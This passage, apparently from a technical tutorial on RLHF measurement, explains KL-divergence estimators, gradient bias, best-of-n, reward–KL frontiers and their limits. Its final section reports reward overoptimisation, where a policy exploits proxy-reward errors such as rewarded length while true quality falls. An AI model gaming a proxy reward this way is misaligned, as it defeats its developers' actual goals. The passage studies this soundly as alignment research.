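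Training logs may not show whether a reported KL divergence is a total or a per-token figure. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the `kl` metric of one of its training programs as the average KL divergence between the model and the reference model on completions. This could mean either, so a reader has to check the code.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

The procedure above averages the log-ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called this estimator k1 and compared it with two alternatives. All three use the ratio r = ref(y | x) / π(y | x) for responses drawn from the policy. Schulman tested them on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL divergence is known. The table gives bias and single-sample standard deviation as multiples of that true value.

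| Estimator | Formula | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

An unbiased estimator is right on average, even if single estimates vary widely. k1 is unbiased because its average is the definition of reverse KL, but it is very noisy when the two models are close. At a true KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k3's advantage is nearly gone.

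k2 is never negative and varies less than k1, but it is biased. Its average is half the sum of the log-ratio's variance and the square of the KL divergence. For close models, the squared term is tiny and half the variance is about equal to the KL divergence, so the bias is small. For distant models, k2 is useless on whole responses: at a true KL of 10 nats, its average is at least 50.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's responses is 1, because weighting each ratio ref/π by π leaves the reference model's probabilities, which add up to 1. The extra term therefore averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise, and since log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

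The yes-or-no example, with its true KL of 0.193 nats, shows the arithmetic:

| | "Yes" (80% of draws) | "No" (20% of draws) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

With few samples, k1 can average below zero, even though a true KL divergence is never negative. Replacing the negative values with zero makes the estimate worse. Here it would raise the average to 0.376, nearly twice the true value.

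k3's guarantee also has a condition. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of documentation for another training library, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy. On text from any other source it is still nonnegative, but it estimates neither reverse nor forward KL. A plausible-looking k3 figure computed on stored responses is therefore easy to mistake for a KL divergence.

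### When k3 fails, and a better estimate

Schulman's results suggest that k3 is the best choice, but Amini and colleagues found the opposite on an actual language model. They used DPO to train GPT-2, a small early model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The estimates below use one response per prompt and are averaged over the prompts.

| Estimator | Average estimate (nats) | Standard deviation |
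|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact token-level sums | 6.76 | 0.11 |

k3 varied about 16 times as much as k1. The cause is the ratio r, which becomes enormous for a response that the reference model often gives and the policy almost never does. Here those were negative reviews. For some prompts, the variance of k3 has no upper limit. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing r. They also tried weighting the extra term optimally instead of adding it in full, and the result was no less noisy than k1.

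The policy that drops B in the first table shows how this happens. It produces B in only 1% of responses, but for each of those r is 49 and k3 is 44.1, so together they contribute 0.44 of the 0.62 nats. A sample of 50 responses has a 60% chance of containing no B. In that case, k3 averages about 0.18 nats, while k1 averages about 0.67, which is close to the true value. k3 is therefore least reliable when a policy has dropped something that the reference model does.

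The third row of the table uses a method that Amini and colleagues introduced for language models. The policy generates responses as before, but at each position the evaluator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over all possible next tokens, regardless of which token the policy sampled. Adding these values over the response gives the estimate. The only randomness left is in the text that precedes each token. The method is unbiased, never gives a negative result and never has a higher variance than k1. In this experiment, it was about as precise as k1 with twice as many samples. The extra computation is small, because both models already produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

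Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory, because modern vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens by the estimate in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). One shortcut merges all but the most probable tokens into a single token. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this can understate the true divergence but never overstate it, because it ignores differences within the merged group. *EMA Policy Gradient* computes the contribution of the most probable tokens exactly and estimates the rest by sampling, which keeps the result unbiased.

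### Why a good estimate can give a wrong training gradient

Training software adjusts a model using a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change some quantity. The formula that the software minimises is called the loss. Tang and Munos show that penalising KL divergence by putting an estimator of it in the loss and letting the software differentiate it usually gives the wrong gradient. The KL divergence depends on the policy through both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. The software treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it ignores how changing the policy would change their frequency.

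In the yes-or-no example, let p be the policy's probability of "yes". At p = 0.8, the reverse KL rises at a rate of log 4, or 1.39 nats per unit of p. Differentiating each estimator and averaging over the policy's responses gives different results:

- **k1** gives 0. For "yes" the derivative is 1.25 and for "no" it is −5, and 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. The penalty adds noise but does not hold the policy back.
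- **k2** gives 1.39, which is correct, although k2 is the biased estimator.
- **k3** gives 1.88, which is the rate at which forward KL rises.

The same pattern holds for any pair of distributions. Tang and Munos add that penalising each token separately gives at best part of the gradient for a whole response, because an early token also affects how far the models diverge later.

The correct way to use k1 is to subtract it from the reward, as early RLHF systems did. The reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with a high log-ratio less probable, which supplies the part of the gradient that differentiating k1 directly misses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular later method, puts k3 in the loss instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics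 problems.

| Estimator and position | Gradient of reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable, but k1 in the reward gave better results. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, its accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Shah and colleagues say k3 in the loss is stable because it minimises a forward KL at each token, so it still pulls the policy towards the reference model.

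The error matters more when the two models are far apart. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a small KL divergence, the correct gradient and the k3 gradient led to similar rewards at each level of divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter model, the k3 gradient reduced reverse KL only slightly.

Noise in the gradient also affects a trained model's reward and KL divergence. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with their exact token-level method and 18 with the ordinary sampled gradient. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence, 76% came from the exact method.

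A paper's training formula may therefore show a reverse KL penalty that the code did not apply. An evaluator can still measure the finished policy's KL divergence correctly, regardless of which penalty was applied in training. The k3 estimator is a poor way to apply a reverse KL penalty when used in the loss, but it can still be a reasonable way to report a small divergence.

### The best-of-n formula

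Some systems leave the model's parameters alone. They draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n. This changes the distribution of responses that users receive, so it also has a KL divergence from the reference model. Computing the probability of a response under best-of-n is difficult, but a simple formula gives its reverse KL:

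KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that have a lower reward than response y. Best-of-n selects y when y is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all have lower rewards. This makes y about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as it is under the reference model, so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n.

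| n | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10 |

When a system picks the best of n responses from the reference model, its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of n. A trained policy with a reverse KL of 10 nats is as far from its reference model as a system that picks the best of 60,000 responses.

The formula is exact if no two responses have the same reward and no single response has more than a negligible probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Suppose a reward marks each response as pass or fail, and half of the reference model's responses pass. With 16 draws, at least one almost certainly passes. If the system picks at random among the passing responses, its output is the reference model's output with the failures removed, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Drawing more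 responses would raise the formula's value but leave the true divergence at 0.69. The formula can also overstate the divergence when answers are short, because a few of them may account for most of the probability.

The size of the KL divergence for best-of-n depends heavily on its direction. Under the conditions that make the formula exact, the forward KL is n − 1 − log n. For n = 16, the forward KL is 12.2 nats, while the reverse KL is 1.84 nats. The forward KL is much larger because best-of-n almost never returns the low-reward responses that the reference model often gives.

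### Where in a response the divergence lies

A total KL divergence of 10 nats over 500 tokens could come from a small difference at every token or a large one at a few. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined this for DPO in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They drew 1,000 tokens from the DPO policy at each position of a response and averaged the log-ratios. The difference between the policy and its reference model was largest in the early tokens and shrank as the response went on.

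The preference data may explain part of this. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on shortened responses and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with only the first 40% of each response and 69.9% with the first 25%. If the opening is usually enough to show which response people preferred, training would probably change the opening most.

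A per-token average hides where the divergence is concentrated. If a 500-token response has a total divergence of 10 nats, 8 of them in the first 20 tokens, the policy diverges by 0.4 nats per token there and by about 0.004 in the remaining 480, but the average is 0.02. Longer responses would lower the average further without bringing the opening any closer to the reference model.

Low divergence late in a response can also be misleading, because each token's term compares the two models after the same text, which the policy wrote. If the policy begins with a refusal where the reference model would have begun with an answer, the reference model may well continue the refusal in much the same way. The later terms are then small, even though the reference model would rarely have produced the whole response. Qi and colleagues conclude that current methods align mainly the first few tokens, but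 the KL pattern alone supports only the narrower claim that the policy makes most of its unusual choices early.

### What a report must state

A paper that gives only "KL = 0.05" could be describing 400-token responses that are 20 nats from the reference model or whole responses that have barely changed. To make the number usable, a report must state:

- **Direction:** reverse or forward, and which model generated the responses.
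- **Unit:** nats or bits (10 nats is 14.4 bits), and whether the figure is per response or per token. A per-token figure also needs the average length and the method of averaging.
- **Prompts:** where they came from, how many there were and how many responses the model gave to each.
- **Temperature:** the value used for sampling and for scoring, along with any limit on length.
- **Reference model:** the exact version, since the distance from the original pretrained model and the distance from the fine-tuned one are different quantities.
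- **Estimator:** k1, k2, k3 or exact token-level sums, with a standard error. If training used a different estimator, the report should name that too.

A KL measurement can be reported completely in a few sentences, for example, "Reverse KL from the supervised fine-tuned model was 8.3 nats per response (standard error 0.2). We sampled one response to each of 500 held-out prompts and summed the exact token-level KL over each response. Sampling and scoring both used temperature 1, and responses averaged 210 tokens."

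## Comparing models on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence

A policy's reward and KL divergence depend on the training method, how long training ran, and how strongly it penalised distance from the reference model. To compare methods, researchers therefore run each one at several settings and plot reward against KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) calls each plot a reward–KL trade-off curve and prefers the method whose curve lies above the others. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much divergence the user will accept.

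### Drawing the frontier

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the reference model, the test prompts, the length limit, the sampling temperature and the reward that will score the responses.
2. Train each method at several settings of whatever controls its distance from the reference model. For DPO this is β, for PPO it is β or a target KL divergence, and for best-of-n it is the number of draws. Give every method a similar number of tuning runs.
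3. Save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at intervals during training. Sample responses from each one, and compute the average reward and the reverse KL from the same responses.
4. Plot reward on the vertical axis and KL divergence on the horizontal axis. For each method, drop any point if another of its points has at least as much reward at the same or a lower KL divergence. The remaining points form the method's frontier.
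5. Compare the frontiers at equal KL divergence, with error bars.

Two methods rarely have points at exactly the same KL divergence, so comparing their rewards at equal KL usually requires interpolation. Suppose method A reaches a reward of 1.50 at 4 nats, while method B reaches 1.20 at 3 nats and 1.40 at 5 nats. A straight line between B's points gives 1.30 at 4 nats. B can achieve this average reward by picking one of its two policies at random for each response, with a KL divergence of 4 nats or less. A therefore leads by 0.20. If each measured reward has an independent standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval on the lead is about ±0.12, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lead.

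That interval does not include variation between training runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a summarisation model with GRPO five times at the same listed settings. The highest increase in expected reward over the reference model ranged from 0.249 to 0.277 across the five runs. Their best GRPO run at any setting reached 0.282, just above that range. An evaluator therefore needs several runs per setting to distinguish a better method from a lucky run. Keeping only the highest checkpoints also favours lucky measurements, so the evaluator should measure the frontier points again on fresh prompts.

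### Why one point per method proves little

Suppose a paper reports a reward of 1.5 at a KL divergence of 4 nats for one method and 1.8 at 8 nats for another. These results don't show which method is better, because the first method might reach 2.1 at 8 nats, or its reward might already have stopped rising.

Even a model that has both higher reward and lower KL divergence than another may only be better tuned. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained 13 policies with PPO and 13 with GRPO. The highest gain in each run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 for PPO and from 1.886 to 2.117 for GRPO. Every GRPO run had more than twice the gain of the worst PPO run, but the best runs of the two methods differed by less than 2%.

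A comparison isn't fair just because every method uses the same settings, since the same β can lead to different KL divergences and a setting that suits one method may not suit another. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write about 100 alternatives to the DPO loss. They trained a model with each one at shared settings and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The best new loss scored 7.978 and DPO scored 7.888, a difference of 0.090. A publicly released DPO model built from the same recipe scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed by nearly as much (0.078). On a second test, the new loss won 10.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 11.2%.

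### What to put on the vertical axis

Reward accuracy does not work as the vertical axis, because a policy can reach 100% with almost no KL divergence. In the first section's example, the best policies for β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have KL divergences of 0.26, 0.92 and 1.95 nats, and all three have a reward accuracy of 100% because they give responses A, B and C implicit rewards in the right order. The best policy for β = 100 would also have a reward accuracy of 100%, at about 0.00002 nats, because a larger β shrinks the changes in log-probability without reversing their order. The frontier would be a flat line, and a policy that hardly differs from the reference model would appear to have the best trade-off.

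Expected reward doesn't have this problem. At β = 100 it would be 0.604, compared with 0.60 for the reference model and 1.93 for the best policy at β = 0.25. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs is still worth reporting beside the plot, but it can't replace expected reward on the axis.

### Three published plots

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 report frontiers for GPT-2 Large trained on the film-review task from the first section, in which a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. Their vertical axes differ, and none of them shows reward accuracy.

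| Plot | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (2023) | Expected reward from the classifier | Reverse KL per response |
| f-DPO (2023) | Expected reward from the classifier | Several divergences, including reverse and forward KL |
| EXO (2024), main plot | Classifier's log odds that the text is positive | Reverse KL per response |
| EXO (2024), appendix | "Classifier accuracy", computed from the log odds | Reverse KL per response |

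On the film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's reward. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each one optimises it. For summarisation and dialogue, they had no true reward and reported win rates judged by GPT-4, so their comparison of reward against KL divergence covers only the film-review task.

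**f-DPO.** In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to other divergences, such as forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. They fixed β at 0.1 for DPO and tried four penalty coefficients for PPO. DPO had the better frontier for each divergence. Subtracting a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward made PPO training unstable. PPO did better when the penalty was a separate term in the loss, so a poor frontier for PPO can reflect how the penalty was implemented.

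The choice of divergence also affects how varied a policy's responses are, which a reward–KL plot doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues trained dialogue models with different divergences, reverse KL gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2%) and the lowest entropy (12.25), a measure of variety. Forward KL gave an accuracy of 54.3% and an entropy of 13.01.

**EXO.** Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced efficient exact optimization (EXO) in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They argue that DPO in effect minimises KL(best policy || policy), which penalises a policy for missing any response that the best policy gives. A model that cannot match the best policy exactly then spreads its probability too widely. EXO instead minimises KL(policy || best policy), which favours concentrating on the best policy's main responses. Each point on their plot of reward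 against KL divergence is a checkpoint, measured with four responses to each of 512 prompts. EXO reached a higher reward than DPO and PPO at the same KL divergence.

The accuracy in Ji and colleagues' appendix is the classifier's log odds converted into a probability that the text is positive, and doesn't involve preference pairs. This conversion can change which policy looks better. Suppose half of policy A's responses have log odds of 10 and the other half −2, while all of policy B's have log odds of 3. A has the higher average log odds, 4 against 3, but after conversion A averages 56% and B averages 95%. A frontier therefore applies only to the reward and scale used to measure it.

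### The best possible frontier

These plots show which of the tested methods did best, but not how much better a method could do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest gain that any policy can achieve at a given KL divergence. Their result follows from the formula for the best policy, which in logarithms is

log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Averaging both sides over the best policy's responses gives the reverse KL on the left. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives minus the forward KL:

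reverse KL = (policy's expected reward)/β − log Z(x)

−forward KL = (reference model's expected reward)/β − log Z(x)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z(x), and multiplying by β gives

gain = β × (reverse KL + forward KL)

In one passage, the paper calls KL(policy || reference) the forward divergence, although this is the reverse KL in the formula above.

The smallest example has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.

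| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy's probability of the better response | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Gain in expected reward | 0.231 | 0.381 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.111 | 0.328 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.120 | 0.434 |
| β × (reverse KL + forward KL) | 0.231 | 0.381 |

No policy with a reverse KL of 0.111 nats can gain more than 0.231. The divergence in the second column is three times that in the first, and the gain is 1.65 times as large.

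The vertical gap between a policy and this limit also measures how far the policy is from the best policy. Ji and colleagues showed that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(policy || best policy). So if the two policies have the same KL divergence from the reference model, the gap in reward is β times the KL divergence from the policy to the best policy. Yang and colleagues proved the same relation as an upper bound on that divergence. With β = 0.5, a policy whose reward is 0.05 below the limit is 0.1 nats from the best policy. A policy that reaches the limit has therefore changed the reference model's probabilities only in accordance with the reward, at least on the tested prompts.

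### Estimating the limit from the reference model

The best policy is just the reference model with its responses reweighted by reward, so an evaluator can estimate the limit without training anything:

1. Draw many responses to a prompt from the reference model and score them with the reward model.
2. Choose a value of β, and give each response a weight proportional to exp(reward/β), so that the weights add up to 1.
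3. Subtract the plain average of the rewards from their weighted average. The result is the estimated gain.
4. Divide the weighted average by β and subtract the logarithm of the plain average of exp(reward/β). The result is the estimated reverse KL.
5. Average both estimates over the prompts, and repeat with other values of β to trace the whole curve.

In the two-response example, suppose the sample contains each response once. At β = 1 the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the weighted average reward is 0.731 and the gain is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. The unweighted average of exp(reward) is (2.718 + 1)/2 = 1.859, whose logarithm is 0.620, so the reverse KL is 0.731 − 0.620 = 0.111 nats.

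Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough for the estimate, but that a small β required more. When β is small, almost all the weight goes to the few responses with the highest rewards, and a small sample may contain none of the best ones. Curves from 10 or 100 responses were too low and stopped too early.

The KL divergence estimated from n responses cannot exceed log n, which it reaches when a single response has all the weight. This limit is 2.3 nats for 10 responses and 9.2 nats for 10,000. Evaluating a policy at 15 nats would require more than three million responses per prompt, so the method is practical only for moderate divergences.

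No policy can exceed the limit, so a point well above the curve indicates a measurement error. The KL estimate may be too low, the prompts may differ, or the sample used to estimate the limit may be too small.

### The square-root rule

The older rule of thumb is that reward rises with the square root of KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the reward model's score eventually roughly followed this rule for both PPO and best-of-n. The rule agrees with Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula exactly when the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the formula as disproving the rule.

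Suppose the rewards for a prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(reward/β) and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The gain is therefore σ²/β. Reverse and forward KL are both σ²/(2β²), so the exact formula gives β × σ²/β² = σ²/β, as it should. Eliminating β leaves

gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

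With σ = 1, the highest possible gain is 1 at 0.5 nats, 2 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats.

For other rewards, the rule is a good approximation close to the reference model, where reverse and forward KL are nearly equal. Further away, the gain also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The rewards in the two-response example have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rule predicts gains of 0.236 at 0.111 nats and 0.405 at 0.328 nats, compared with true gains of 0.231 and 0.381. A policy that always gives the better response reaches the maximum gain of 0.5 at 0.69 nats. The rule predicts 0.59 there and keeps rising as KL increases. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, Mroueh and Nitsure had already proved that a square root is an upper limit on the gain when extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. The square root is a useful first guess, and the estimator gives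 the actual curve for a particular model and reward.

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n is hard to beat because its gain is close to the largest possible at the same KL divergence. The table compares the two gains for σ = 1.

| n | Reverse KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
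| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

Yang and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified language model that draws every token independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens. As responses get longer, best-of-n becomes equivalent to the best policy at a KL divergence of log n.

### How close current methods come

On two tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and best-of-n with the limit. For safety, a 7-billion-parameter model responded to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. They estimated the limit from 10,000 responses per prompt and tried up to 10,000 draws for best-of-n. The table shows each method's highest gain within the KL range of the estimated limit, which ended at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summarisation.

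| | Safety | Share of the limit | Summarisation | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best of all runs | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best of all runs | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The close agreement between best-of-n and the limit at the far right of the plot is partly a result of how the limit is estimated. With a very small β, the estimate is the highest reward among 10,000 responses, which is also the reward that best-of-10,000 obtains. The agreement at lower divergences is better evidence that best-of-n is near the limit, because the two calculations differ there.

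Run-to-run variation in the GRPO results is too small to explain the gap for PPO and GRPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation. Incomplete training could also explain the gap, since Ziegler and colleagues closed most of a similar one on a small model by training for longer. The tasks also differ, because best-of-n searches for a good response to each test prompt, whereas a trained policy has to apply what it learned from other prompts.

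Reaching 8.2 nats with best-of-n requires generating 10,000 responses for every one the user sees, while a trained policy generates only one. A reward–KL plot doesn't show this extra computation, so a method on the frontier may still be impractical. Rafailov and colleagues considered best-of-n computationally impractical even for moderate n, and on their dialogue task it stopped improving at about 128 responses per prompt.

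The study did not include DPO, which has no explicit reward model, so it is still unclear how close DPO's frontier on film reviews came to the limit. Researchers could measure this with the same estimator, since the sentiment classifier can score responses from the reference model.

### Whether KL divergence can compare different methods

Gao and colleagues argue against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They optimised policies against reward models of various sizes and found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

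Two policies with equal KL divergence from the reference model need not be equally optimised. One reason is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its responses with "Sure!", and a policy opens all of its responses that way but then continues as the reference model would. Its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as from picking the best of 270 responses from the reference model. If the opening doesn't affect the reward, the policy gains no reward from this change.

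Conversely, a change that is small on average can matter a great deal if it is concentrated on a few prompts. A policy that diverges from the reference model by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and not at all on the rest, has an average divergence of only 0.01 nats.

The 2026 results support this objection. On the safety task, the best PPO and GRPO runs achieved about three-quarters of the reward gain possible within the same range of KL divergence. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with 75% of the highest possible gain would have the same reward as the best policy at 56% of its KL divergence, so the rest of its divergence would have added nothing to reward. KL divergence therefore overstates how much PPO has optimised for reward compared with best-of-n.

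Despite the objection, rewards can still be compared at equal KL divergence, because this comparison measures a method's efficiency rather than the amount of optimisation. The limit on reward at a given divergence depends only on the reference model, the reward and the prompts, so it is the same for every method. When PPO falls below it, PPO has used more divergence than its reward required. This is a fair criticism if the user wants to avoid divergence itself. If the user is instead concerned about lost ability, the plot can't show whether the extra divergence is harmless, as with "Sure!", or causes the loss.

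The method that uses KL divergence most efficiently doesn't always produce the best policy. Gao and colleagues also scored responses with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but its peak score from the larger model was higher.

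## Setting a limit on KL divergence when the reward is only a proxy

The frontiers in the previous section do not account for errors in the reward. In practice, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. Researchers call its score the proxy reward and the standard it approximates the gold reward. As a policy moves away from the reference model, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and may then fall. To avoid this overoptimisation, a developer needs to know the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks.

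### Why the proxy becomes less reliable with distance

In a made-up example, a prompt has three possible responses. B is a good answer with a gold reward of 1, while A and C are worthless and have gold rewards of 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2. The table shows the best policy for this proxy reward at three values of β.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
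|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.262 | 0.699 | 0.039 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.776 | 0.117 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 1.51 | 0.47 | 2.01 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from A to B, and both rewards rise. Later it shifts probability from B to C. The proxy reward nearly triples overall, but the gold reward ends up below the reference model's.

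Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why a weaker penalty makes such errors worse. The best policy for the proxy reward is the best policy for the gold reward with each probability multiplied by exp(error/β) and then rescaled. The error on C is 2, so its multiplier is about 7 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25.

Testing the reward model on the reference model's responses would hardly reveal this error. It averages only 0.02 there, and 98% of random pairs don't contain C. For the last policy in the table, it averages 1.04. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general limit on this growth. The error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by

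√(average of π(y | x) / train(y | x) over the policy's responses)

where train(y | x) is the distribution of responses that the reward model learned from, and the prompts are of the same kind. If those responses came from the reference model, the last policy has a factor of 5.3. The root-mean-square error is 0.2, so the limit is 1.05, just above the actual error.

The factor is always at least exp(KL/2), which is 148 at 10 nats. The limit is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. But at 10 nats, good reward accuracy on the training distribution guarantees very little about accuracy on the policy's own responses.

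### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation systematically in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

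With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

PPO: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes how much the proxy helps at first, and b describes how quickly its errors offset that gain. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the reference model, because its slope is infinite there.

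The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This gives d = a/(2b) and a peak gain of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

| d | Reverse KL (nats) | Approximate n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |

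The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping somewhat early. Stopping at 4 nats gives 96% of the highest gain and takes about a tenth as many draws as going to the peak.

For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1, the KL divergence at the peak, d², is 7.4 nats if b = 0.5 and 20 nats if b = 0.4. A modest error in estimating b can therefore greatly change the KL limit.

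Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked at a higher KL divergence and reached a higher value. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. Four times as much data gave much better results, while four passes over the same data did no better than one. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A developer might therefore be able to use a small policy to find a rough KL limit for a larger one, although two sizes are not much evidence.

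Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to patterns that hold in the training data and fail outside it. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, a policy can keep earning proxy reward by writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward, rather than falling.

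One of the paper's examples also shows the limits of using a model as the gold standard. The question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which doesn't include any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

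### A KL penalty as a form of early stopping

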